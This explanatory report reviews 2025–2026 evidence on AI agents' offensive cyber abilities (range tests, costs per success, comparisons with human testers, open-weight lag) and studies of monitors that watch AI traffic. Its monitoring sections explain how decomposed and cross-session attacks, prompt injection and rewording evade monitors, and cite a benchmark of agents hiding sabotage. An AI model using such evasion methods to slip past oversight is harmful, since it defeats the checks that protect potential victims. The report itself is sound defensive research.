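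No security team was watching Zero Energy or responding to alerts, so AISI could not tell whether the models would have escaped notice. Projects such as *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) have begun to add defenders to such ranges. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection that did not work in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onward.

The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most companies. This could have hindered the models by leaving them fewer ways in, or helped them by leaving less to search. They also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI calls the results a lower bound on the models' abilities, since better surrounding software, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could all improve performance.

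OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating. They are good evidence that the models can devise a new attack, but weaker evidence that they can carry one out from start to finish, because the foothold was accidental.

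The jump from no successes to all successes also exaggerates the difference between the models, because a range scored only on completed runs doesn't measure partial progress. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, tokens or different instructions. Graded tests show a large but less dramatic improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on multi-step scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On challenges involving real software and hardware, it rose from 17% to 39% at the "Hard" level, and neither model solved any at the level above.

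### Where the savings come from

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that evaluators ask how much an AI model reduces the cost of an attack. They argue that complex attacks have been limited to well-funded groups because some phases require scarce expertise or months of work. If AI reduces the expertise or time those phases require, many more people can carry out the whole attack.

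The method is modeled on how statisticians measure inflation by tracking the prices of a fixed basket of goods. Rodriguez and colleagues assembled a set of typical attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks. For each type of attack, they look for the bottlenecks, the phases that require the most time, effort or skill from attackers. Evaluators then test a model on those phases, measuring how long it takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets.

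Speeding up a bottleneck can save more labour than fully automating an easy phase. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack takes a team 100 hours, including 60 to find a way in and 5 to write deceptive emails. A model that writes all the emails saves 5% of the labour, while one that halves the time needed to find a way in saves 30%. A high score on an easy phase may therefore do little to reduce the cost of an attack. The method's weakness is its cost estimates, which rest partly on experts' opinions and which Rodriguez and colleagues admit are subjective.

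Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model of the time, solved 11 of 50 challenges and only 1 of the 12 hardest. The researchers concluded that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale. The result is now of historical interest, but it is still useful to ask which phases of an attack have become cheap.

Agents save money most directly by replacing paid labour with computing. They also make it easy to run several attempts at once. If each run has a 30% chance of success and the runs are independent, ten runs have a 97% chance of at least one success. Running them simultaneously costs as much as running them in sequence but takes only as long as the slowest run. A human team would need ten times as many people to do the same.

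Recovering from errors can greatly raise an agent's chance of completing a long attack, even if the agent gets no better at any single step. If an agent fails at one step in five and every failure ends the run, it will finish a 32-step chain less than once in a thousand attempts. If it can notice a failure and retry the step once, with the same chance of success, it will finish 27% of the time. With up to two retries per step, it will finish 77% of the time.

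Retrying does not always help a real agent, because the same misunderstanding can make every attempt fail. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on lateral movement in a simulated Windows network. The agents did best when an expert had written the plan, but they still failed often. Many failures came from badly formed commands, unstable equipment, and confusion about which passwords the agent held and what it had already done.

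A better harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, can correct some of these faults without any change to the model. The consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. A ranking can therefore go out of date even if no one releases a new model, and withholding the best model may protect potential victims less than the ranking suggests.

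### Cost per success

The price of a run means little without the chance that it works. If failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, the expected cost of a success is

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a full 100-million-token run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, which did not finish. The table uses that price for every success rate to show the effect of reliability alone. A more capable model may cost more per token, and a run that finishes early will use fewer tokens.

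| Runs finished | Cost per success at $85 a run |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | $850 |
| 3 of 10 | $283 |
| 6 of 10 | $142 |
| 7 of 10 | $121 |

These figures are rough because they come from a small number of runs. With 3 successes in 10 runs, uncertainty in the success rate alone means the cost per success could be anywhere from about $130 to nearly $1,300.

AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours for the same range. At $60 an hour, the rate that Lin and colleagues use for a professional tester, that comes to $1,200. An agent whose runs cost $85 each is cheaper if it succeeds more than about one time in 14. This assumes that a failed run has no consequences beyond the computing bill, which is true in a range. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the victim, who can block the way in before the next attempt.

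A low price per run doesn't help if an agent always gets stuck at the same step. AISI estimated that a run by DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $1.19. At that price, one success in about 240 attempts would match the $283 in the table. But if the model lacks an ability that one of the steps requires, it will fail there however many times it is run. Ten failures aren't enough to tell whether a model succeeds rarely or can't succeed at all, since even a model with a true success rate of 25% has about a 1 in 18 chance of failing ten times in a row.

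Every completed Astra run on Zero Energy succeeded, so the cost per success is roughly the median cost of a run, which was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was about 60% cheaper. The average costs could be higher than these medians if a few runs were unusually long.

The calculation works only within one range. The $168 figure for the hardened network is lower than the $283 figure for the weak one because the models, token prices and starting positions differed, so the comparison doesn't show that a hardened network is cheaper to break into.

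A test on a real system had costs of a similar order of magnitude. AISI used several advanced models to look for weaknesses in a real cloud system, and one of them found a five-step path by which an ordinary user could reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding the path cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. Someone who didn't know in advance which model would succeed would pay closer to the larger sum.

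All these figures leave out much of what a criminal has to pay for:

- servers, accounts and other infrastructure for the attack;
- finding and choosing targets worth attacking;
- selling or using whatever the attack yields;
- the risk of arrest.

The last two may be the largest for someone seeking money, and a cheaper break-in reduces neither. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release brought no catastrophe. The same two factors may help explain why, as may the safeguards on the public version.

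Some attackers will pay less than the calculation assumes, because they use stolen accounts or a victim's computers.

### Agents against professionals on a live network

Lin and colleagues made the closest comparison so far between agents and people. With a large research university's permission, they had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in its computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The professionals and agents all received ordinary student accounts. Each professional worked for up to ten hours and was paid $2,000. The agents included existing products and ARTEMIS, a framework the researchers built, in which a supervising agent assigns tasks to other agents and a separate component checks their findings.

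The stronger of the two ARTEMIS versions, which combined models from several companies, came second overall, behind one of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. The weaker version, which used only GPT-5, also submitted 11 findings, of which about 6 were valid, and it beat half of the professionals. The scoring gave extra credit for technical difficulty as well as for the seriousness of a weakness. With only ten people and one run of each version, the ranking could easily have been different.

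The version of the agent that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional on an average American salary. The study's abstract mentions the second place alongside a cost of $18 an hour, but that was the cost of a different version, which came seventh.

Cost per valid finding gives a fuller comparison. Over ten hours, the GPT-5 version spent about $30 for each valid finding and the stronger version about $66. At $60 an hour, a professional with a typical result of between six and seven valid findings would cost about $92 for each. The best professional would cost about $46, although that figure is too low because this person had done a good deal of reconnaissance before the timed work began. In 2025, the best agent therefore cost less per finding than a typical professional but more than the best one. These figures count trivial and serious weaknesses equally. They also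 leave out the cost of the researchers who watched each agent throughout, ready to stop it, which a criminal might not bother to do.

ARTEMIS gained most from working in parallel. When a scan turned up something interesting, it immediately started another agent to investigate, and at its peak it had eight running at once. One of the professionals, by contrast, noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS was less good at judging what it had found, and once reported a successful login when the site had only sent it back to the login page. It also tended to submit a finding and move on, while the best professionals would use a weakness to get further in.

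Other differences between ARTEMIS and the professionals came from their tools. ARTEMIS could not operate graphical interfaces properly, so it missed a serious weakness that 80% of the professionals found. But it broke into an old server whose page the professionals' browsers refused to open. When the researchers gave it hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main difficulty was knowing where to look.

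Two of the other agents, including Claude Code, refused the task. ARTEMIS ran the same underlying models without any refusals, so whether a model refuses depends partly on the software around it.

The test was more realistic than a simulated range but lacked a real defence. The university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Professional tests also usually last one or two weeks, which would give people more time to follow up their findings. The models date from 2025. Two of the weaknesses that limited ARTEMIS were poor judgement about where to look and a tendency to move on too soon. If Zero Energy is a fair guide, the Astra models had largely overcome both a year later.

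### What beginners can now do

Cheap expertise matters more if people with no expertise of their own can use it. RAND, an American research institute, first tested this with chatbots. Participants ranged from novices to technically experienced people, some with a security background. They had up to eight hours and could consult the best models of August 2025, but they almost never solved the harder capture-the-flag challenges. Overall, RAND found no statistically significant benefit from the AI.

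In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process stopped responding. They conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same.

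The models had improved, and the agent did the work itself instead of advising a person, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. The agent's role was probably important, because advice is of little use to someone who cannot carry it out or tell why it failed. The study shows that the task needed little skill, but it does not show beginners doing it, because RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves.

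These were puzzles with known solutions and no defenders. An unskilled attacker would still have to choose a target, deal with a security team and recognise when the agent had gone wrong. RAND concludes that future tests should include people who detect and resist the attack.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The strongest results come from closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Users of open-weight models can remove the safeguards and avoid monitoring, so the delay before open-weight models catch up gives defenders time to prepare.

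AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It compares the release dates of open-weight and closed models with similar results. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier, in November 2025. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has so few of them.

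Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 with a plan to publish its parameters later that month, soon shortened the gap by one measure. It finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, little more than three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. K3 was further behind by the average number of steps completed. It averaged 17, close to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged five months earlier, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. CAISI also found that K3 could not complete the most serious stage of attack on any of 41 browser flaws, whereas the leading models completed it on about 20.

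The American models' lead over K3 may be smaller for attackers than it was in the tests, because CAISI and AISI disabled the American models' safeguards before testing them. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal may get more from a weaker model that never refuses than from a stronger one that often does. Open-weight models also cost less to run. On short tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

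OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the delay stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model could match it between March and June 2027. AISI warns against reading its estimate as a forecast. It measured how long open-weight models took to match the leading models of February 2026 and earlier, before the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview. Nobody yet knows whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

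## Tests of monitors that watch requests to an AI model

In provider-side monitoring, an AI company uses a second program, called a monitor, to read its traffic and score how suspicious it is. The monitor is usually another language model or a small classifier. When the score passes a threshold, the company can block the request, stop the agent or ask a person to review it.

A model's own refusals offer little protection against an attack split into harmless-looking steps. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested leading agents on 253 harmful tasks. The agents usually refused a task when given the whole of it, but when it was split into parts they seldom refused and often completed it. Researchers have therefore tested how much of a customer's activity a monitor must read to recognise such an attack, and how many honest customers it flags.

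### What each kind of monitor reads and stores

The simplest monitor scores one request at a time and stores nothing afterwards. Checking a request takes the same amount of computation however long the customer has been working, but the total can still be large because the monitor has to read all the traffic. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models, cites figures showing that the classifiers Anthropic introduced in 2025 added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

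Passing only suspicious requests from a cheap monitor to a more capable one saves money. But if the cheap monitor checks requests one at a time, an attack split into harmless-looking steps may never reach the more capable monitor.

A conversation monitor reads everything said so far each time a new message arrives. The provider has to keep the text only until the conversation ends, but the rereading means that checking long conversations takes a lot of computation.

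Other monitors focus on the agent's tool calls, which are its requests for software to run commands or take other actions. These monitors may use the whole conversation as context, but they score only the agent's current actions. The provider has to keep the calls and their output, which can run to many pages when an agent writes and tests software, but the monitor then has evidence of what happened as well as what the customer claimed to want.

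To recognise an attack spread over several sessions, a monitor has to keep information from one session to the next. Full transcripts take a lot of compute to reread and reveal a great deal about the customer, so most designs keep an extract, such as the most suspicious messages or a list of what the customer has obtained. A smaller extract takes less compute to process, but the monitor has to discard material before it is clear which pieces belong to the same attack.

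Linking several accounts requires information about the customers. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, suggest using payment details, device characteristics, login tokens and network addresses. The provider then has to store more personal data.

### What the studies of 2025 found

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents an inexpensive conversation monitor. According to Pramod and colleagues, the monitor reads all the customer's requests so far, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal, and stops the conversation once that probability passes a threshold. Chen and colleagues tried it with ten models. When the instructions included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning, small models did better than dedicated reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost.

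In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied detection across more than one conversation. They measured it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a monitor ranks a random attack above a random harmless case. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

The researchers first trained a small classifier, Llama Guard 3, on examples of the attacks it would face, which favoured the defender. When it judged single requests, its AUC was 0.89 for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but only 0.76 for pieces of decomposed attacks.

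Brown and colleagues then gave the monitor a memory. For each customer, it kept the 30 most suspicious requests from a history of up to 400, and a model read them together. This raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the small classifier read the requests, but from 0.71 to 0.86 when a larger general-purpose model, Llama 3 70B, read them. The stored requests thus improved detection much more when the model reading them could work out how they fitted together.

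The memory did not solve the false-alarm problem. False positives rose considerably for every classifier Brown and colleagues tried when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a customer's history. Their attack results come mainly from 50 multiple-choice biology questions, and splitting the questions helped attackers less in cybersecurity. Answering a question is also much simpler than running an intrusion.

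Later tests support the main finding of 2025. Pramod and colleagues used nine models to compare monitors that read the whole conversation with monitors that read one message. The conversation monitor had the higher AUC every time, by 0.03 to 0.09. The tests used the same collection of split tasks as Chen and colleagues, so they confirm the result with newer models but not with new attacks.

Some of the detailed results were worse in the retest. When given the instructions that contained worked examples, Gemma 4, the open-weight model used for the main comparison, gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations. No threshold can separate those conversations from attacks that also receive the highest score. Pramod and colleagues had changed some settings, including how often they sampled each score, which may explain part of the difference.

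### The harm window

Most earlier tests asked whether a monitor raised an alarm at any point in an attack. Chen and colleagues did take timing into account, but only by penalising late alarms, so an alarm at the very first request earned full credit. Pramod and colleagues argue that a useful alarm should come when there is evidence of harm and still time to prevent the worst of it. They define a harm window

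W = [E, X],

where E is the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and X is the tool call that carries out the attacker's overall goal. (Their own symbol for X is O_exec.)

One of the test conversations has 72 messages, numbered from 0. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, but the draft has not yet hurt anyone, so an alarm there is early. The window for a timely alarm opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The agent later collects passwords and enters an account, and the window closes at message 68, when the agent sends stolen data to the attacker. An alarm at message 25 or 67 therefore counts as timely, while one at message 71 comes after the data has been sent.

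The window is usually much shorter than this. The median for decomposed attacks was 10 messages, including the tools' replies, so a monitor that checked only occasionally could miss it.

The benchmark contains about 6,200 conversations. For decomposed attacks, it has 582 harmful conversations, 583 harmless ones, and 582 longer versions of the harmful ones with unrelated requests mixed in. Another 1,644 conversations end with the agent refusing to continue. The remaining 2,828 concern prompt injection, in which an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The agent obeys the instruction in two-thirds of these and ignores it in the rest.

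### What the monitors detected, and when

Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen used general-purpose models with different instructions, and three used guard models, which are trained specifically to classify unsafe content. The table shows how four of the general-purpose configurations, all running on Gemma 4, performed on decomposed attacks. The researchers set each threshold in advance using a small set of harmless conversations, aiming to flag 10% of harmless traffic.

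| What the monitor scored | Early alarm | Alarm in the window | Late alarm | Missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Suspicious quotations picked out by a separate call to the model | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 8.0% |

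Monitors that could read the conversation missed far fewer attacks than the one that read a single message. Few alarms from any monitor came late. Most came before the window opened, especially those from the monitor that scored overall intent. Even when Pramod and colleagues picked the most favourable threshold after seeing the results, the best monitor on Gemma 4 raised its first alarm inside the window in only half of the attacks.

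The intent monitor's share of timely alarms was low partly because of how they were counted. The window for a timely alarm opens when the agent agrees to the customer's request, but the monitor often raised the alarm one message earlier, at the request itself. Starting the window one message earlier raised the share from 3.8% to 17.3%, though most of the monitor's alarms still came too early.

Many early alarms had a reasonable basis. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them from three monitors. Eighteen concerned preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or researching a target. Two concerned steps that were already harmful, so the window should have opened sooner, and one had no basis.

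An early alarm can be a fault or a benefit, depending on how the provider responds. If the alarm stops the agent automatically, the provider cuts off a customer who has not yet done any harm and may have an innocent explanation. If it only triggers closer monitoring, an alarm during preparation is what a defender would want. The low share of alarms inside the window is therefore a stronger argument against automatic blocking than against monitoring.

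Adding unrelated requests to the attacks made little difference. On Gemma 4, detection fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. The guard model Llama Guard 4 caught 89.5% of the ordinary decomposed attacks within the 10% limit when it had the benchmark's own list of forbidden behaviour.

The monitors differed more on prompt injection. The monitor that scored the agent's latest action caught 99.7% of these attacks, and 94.9% of its first alarms fell in the window. The one that scored the whole conversation's intent had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. The planted instruction also appears in the harmless conversations, where the agent ignores it, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction cannot distinguish those conversations from attacks. Judging actions is a better general approach, but it helps less in security work, where an intruder and an authorised tester may take the same action.

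The monitors also flagged many conversations that ended in a refusal. Even when the agent refused the first harmful step, monitors that scored its actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations on most models. The intent monitor flagged 82% to 99% on the nine models for which it could meet the 10% limit, often because the refusal mentioned the suspected harm. Pramod and colleagues count these alarms as false positives because no harm followed. A provider looking for attackers might disagree, since the customer had still asked for the harmful steps.

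More computation did not reliably improve detection. Asking Gemma 4 to reason step by step made its output 49 to 80 times longer and raised the AUC by at most 0.036. Similar instructions made Qwen3.6's output 38 to 113 times longer and its detection slightly worse. A model with only 2 billion parameters kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on decomposed attacks when it read the whole conversation, so a monitor may not need to be large if it has the relevant history.

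The false-positive limit is a more serious obstacle. Pramod and colleagues chose 10% because it was the loosest limit they could apply to most of the monitors. They also tried 2% on six combinations, testing each of the three core monitors on Gemma 4 against each of the two kinds of attack. In five of the six, no threshold met the limit because too many harmless conversations received the highest score. These monitors therefore could not be used alone on real traffic, where attacks are rare.

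### Reading the model's internal activity

A text monitor takes a lot of compute because a second model has to read what the first has already processed. A provider can avoid much of that work by using the first model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier, with about 350,000 parameters, on the activations of Beam, a model from their own company, Reflection AI. The classifier keeps a compact record of the conversation and updates its score at every token, so it can raise an alarm while Beam is still writing.

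In a test on cyber misuse, Alfano and colleagues set the monitors to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless agent sessions. The classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text monitor running Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. With 64 people using the system at once, the classifier reduced the amount of text the system could produce by only 0.6%, but that figure doesn't account for the extra graphics processor the classifier ran on.

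They also replayed recorded attacks on Beam by the security company Gray Swan. They counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it before the response ended, and the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Because these were recordings, the attackers could not adapt to the new monitor.

However, activations do not contain history that the model has not seen. Alfano and colleagues had a language model label each passage using the conversation up to that point. If part of an attack still looked innocent in that context, it would be labelled "harmless" and the classifier would learn to allow it. The result is therefore good evidence that providers can check for recognisable cyber misuse with little computation, but much weaker evidence that they can detect attacks split so finely that no passage reveals them.

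### Attacks spread over several sessions

Isak and Dressman measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a harmful task across separate sessions. They gave nine models the parts of two harmful tasks in one prompt, over one conversation or in separate sessions. The average success rate was 18.7% in one prompt, 26% in one conversation and 37.4% in separate sessions, though some models were no more vulnerable when the work was split. Success meant completing at least half of a checklist, so a successful attacker did not always have everything needed.

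Isak and Dressman then built a monitor, Magnet, that ignores what customers say they want and records what they have obtained. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model marks which components the answers supplied, as a row of ones and zeros. The monitor combines the rows with a logical OR:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

A component counts as present in V if it appeared in any session. Suppose an attack requires four components. If one session supplies the first and another supplies the first and third, the customer has two of the four. The monitor raises an alarm when the share of required components present in V passes a chosen threshold.

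The record can be tiny. If the list had 200 components, for example, each customer's record would take up 25 bytes, and records for 10 million customers would take up 250 megabytes. A record like this also reveals less than a stored transcript would. But a person reviewing an alarm would need more than ones and zeros to tell whether it was right.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two alternatives on 336 customer histories, 168 of them attacks and 168 harmless. Their published percentages correspond to the following counts.

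| Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Each session judged alone | 75 | 3 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet's list of components | 126 | 6 |

Both monitors with a memory caught many more attacks than the one without, but raised a few more false alarms. The two differed by only five attacks and one false alarm, too little to show which is better. Magnet has a clearer advantage when a history is crowded. In a separate stress test, the monitor with a 20-message memory caught 59% of attacks at first but only 43% once other material filled its memory. Magnet caught between 62% and 73% throughout.

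Magnet's record only grows, so a web developer who builds login pages, mailing tools and hosting for different clients could eventually collect most of the components of a phishing attack without doing anything wrong. To prevent this, old entries would have to expire, but that would also help a patient attacker. The monitor is also limited to attacks that experts have thought to list.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* tested monitors on attacks against organisations' own agents, such as customer service or data-processing assistants. When the researcher removed the clues visible within a single session, a monitor that judged sessions separately and one that read the full log each lost about half of their detection rate. The full log fitted easily into the model's input, but the model failed to pick out the few messages that mattered. The study's selective memory, limited to 50 fragments,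 held up better. The result is a useful indication of which design works, but the exact rates could easily change because the study used only 54 test cases in each of two sets and one family of monitoring models.

According to the same study, a monitor needs more computation if it keeps reordering the fragments it has stored. A model can reuse earlier computation as long as the beginning of its input stays the same, but it must process reordered fragments again at every check. A selection that changes little therefore requires less computation than one that changes often, even if both contain the same amount of text.

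It also gives a theoretical reason to monitor requests instead of waiting for the logs. If the attacker's goal G shapes the request R, which leads to the agent's actions A, which in turn produce the log L, then no step can add information about the goal:

I(G; R) ≥ I(G; A) ≥ I(G; L)

Here I(G; R) is the information that the request carries about the goal. The inequality holds only if the attacker's goal affects the log solely through the requests. That condition fails if an intruder does some steps by hand or with another company's model, so the argument does not show that detection on the network is unnecessary.

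### How closely the tests resemble real attacks

Only some of these results concern cyber tasks, and none of the studies covers a complete intrusion into a company's network. The table lists what each study tested.

| Study | Harm | Harmless cases | Widest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Mostly biology questions, some cyber | Technical questions that models normally answer | One customer |
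| Pramod and colleagues | Mixed harmful agent tasks, planted instructions | Ordinary tasks, ignored instructions | One conversation |
| Alfano and colleagues | Cyber misuse | Defensive and other harmless agent work | One conversation |
| Isak and Dressman | Phishing, an incendiary device | Ordinary chats, failed attacks | One customer |
| *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* | Attacks on organisations' own agents | Ordinary and suspicious-looking work | Several sessions |

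Most of the attacks are synthetic. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, Gemma 4 wrote the agents' messages and invented the results of their tool calls, so no command ran on a real system. Gemma 4 was also the main monitor, and its results may partly reflect an ability to detect its own writing style. Nine other models produced broadly similar rankings of the monitors, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule out clues shared by all the conversations.

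The timing results also depend on a model's judgement, because Claude Opus 5 decided where the harm windows opened. When a model from another company labelled 40 conversations, it chose the same message in 27. Such disagreements have little effect on whether a monitor is counted as catching an attack, but they can easily change whether an alarm is classed as early or timely.

The attackers in these tests also made little effort to deceive the monitor. Pramod and colleagues let a model reword attacks that a monitor had caught, and at most 5 of 40 then escaped. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a test of AI agents that deliberately hide sabotage, where a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% missed 20 of 40 attacks in all ten tries. A human attacker who plans the whole operation could evade monitors at a rate anywhere between these two results.

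Attacks are far more common in the tests than in real traffic. They made up two-thirds of the conversations that Pramod and colleagues used for decomposed attacks, and half of Isak and Dressman's histories. As in other published tests, this inflates the share of alarms that are correct. About 95% of Magnet's alarms were correct, but it flagged 6 of 168 harmless histories, or 3.6%. At that rate, nearly all of its alarms among real customers would be false.

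The tests contain too few harmless cases to establish the low false-positive rates that a provider needs. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n harmless sessions, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on the 525 harmless conversations in Pramod and colleagues' final evaluation, researchers could conclude only that its rate was below about 0.6%. At the hypothetical provider with 10 million sessions a day, half the alarms would be correct if the false-positive rate were 9 in a million. To show that a monitor's rate was below that, researchers would need about 333,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

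Those sessions would also have to include authorised penetration testers, yet most of the harmless cases in these studies are ordinary chats, office tasks or exam questions. Alfano and colleagues come closest, because they label work such as penetration testing harmless unless its purpose is malicious. But they label credential theft harmful in every case, although an authorised test may require it, so a monitor trained on their labels would learn to flag some legitimate work.

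Older evidence from chemistry suggests that a monitor's false alarm rate can depend heavily on the harmless cases chosen to test it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a monitor wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% from a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, so newer monitors may do better. An overall rate could still hide the false alarms that security professionals face, because their requests are a small part of the traffic.

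The monitors in these tests keep a memory of at most one customer under one identity. The tests therefore leave out the case that Sun and colleagues studied, in which an attack is split across accounts that the provider cannot link. Brown and colleagues argue that opening and verifying new accounts takes effort and can look unusual, and they suggest stricter identity or payment checks. None of the five studies measures how many attacks a provider would detect by linking accounts, or how often it would wrongly link the accounts of unrelated customers.

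## Tests of systems that link events on a network into one attack

An attacker can split an intrusion among AI accounts that no provider can link, but most of the steps still take place on one victim's network. Researchers were trying to connect such steps well before language models. Methods for connecting the alerts that these steps set off already existed when *New Multi-step Worm Attack Model* (2010) defined a multi-step attack as a sequence in which each step depends on the success of the one before.

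The steps of an attack depend on one another, such as when an intruder has to steal a password before using it. Defenders can look for the links this leaves between steps, which unrelated events lack. Detection methods differ mainly in which links they use and how much log data they need to find them.

### One chain of events, read four ways

Suppose the intruder at the accountancy firm leaves five events in its logs:

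1. On Monday evening, the bookkeeper's account logs in from an unfamiliar address.
2. The account opens a shared file that contains passwords.
3. The bookkeeper's computer connects to a manager's computer, using the manager's account.
4. On Wednesday, a program on the manager's computer copies the client archive into a single file.
5. The program sends that file to an outside storage service.

The simplest method compares each event with a list of rules. A rule about unfamiliar addresses would probably flag the login, and one about large transfers might flag the upload. No rule would flag the password file, because the bookkeeper has permission to open it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "benign triggers" for alerts where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate. Security teams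 can receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and very few are break-ins, so two minor alerts from a small firm would attract little attention.

Alert correlation groups alerts that share a machine, an account or a period of time. According to *A Hierarchical Security Events Correlation Model for Real-time Cyber Threat Detection* (2023), a widely cited survey divides the work into processing the alerts, reducing their number, linking them and ranking the results, but researchers have never settled on a standard approach. At the firm, the login and upload alerts came two days apart and involved different accounts and computers. A connection between the two computers links the two alerts, but it raised no alert itself, so a system that reads only alerts would never find it.

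*MAAC* (2020) notes that grouping alerts by shared features ignores the logical relationship between them, while correlation rules written in advance recognise only known attacks. A longer time window would cover two alerts raised two days apart, but it would also include two days of everyone's ordinary work. An AI agent that ran a five-step attack within an hour would be easier to catch with a time window than a person who took a week.

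Anomaly detection software learns what is normal on a network and scores how far each new event departs from it, so it needs no description of the attack. Event 4 would score highly because the manager's computer has never copied the whole client archive before. The firm's first genuine move to a new storage service would also score highly.

Someone also has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm. Many detectors use the highest score from a period that is assumed to be free of attacks. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, show that this choice fixes the number of false alarms almost by accident. If harmless scores follow the same pattern before and after, and the quiet period contained N of them, then among M new harmless items the expected number of false alarms is

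M / (N + 1).

With 10,000 items in the quiet period and 100,000 afterwards, that is about ten. When Moon and colleagues gave the same trained detector smaller samples of its quiet period, its median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

A provenance graph records which process accessed which file or connection. *Orthrus* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web server that receives a request, opens and reads a page, and sends a reply. The server program, the page and the visitor's address become points in the graph, and each action becomes an arrow between two of them.

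At the accountancy firm, the arrows form an unbroken path from the unfamiliar address to the bookkeeper's session, which also read the password file, and then to the manager's computer, the archive, the packed file and the storage service. The two-day gap does not break the path. A nightly backup would also carry the archive out of the firm, but its path would start with the firm's own scheduling software. The graph would still look the same if the bookkeeper were doing all this from home with the manager's permission.

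Provenance graphs also need detailed logs from both computers. Another difficulty is dependence explosion, in which a program that runs for weeks, such as a file server, handles so many files and connections that nearly everything on the network appears to depend on everything else.

### HOLMES and its scoring rule

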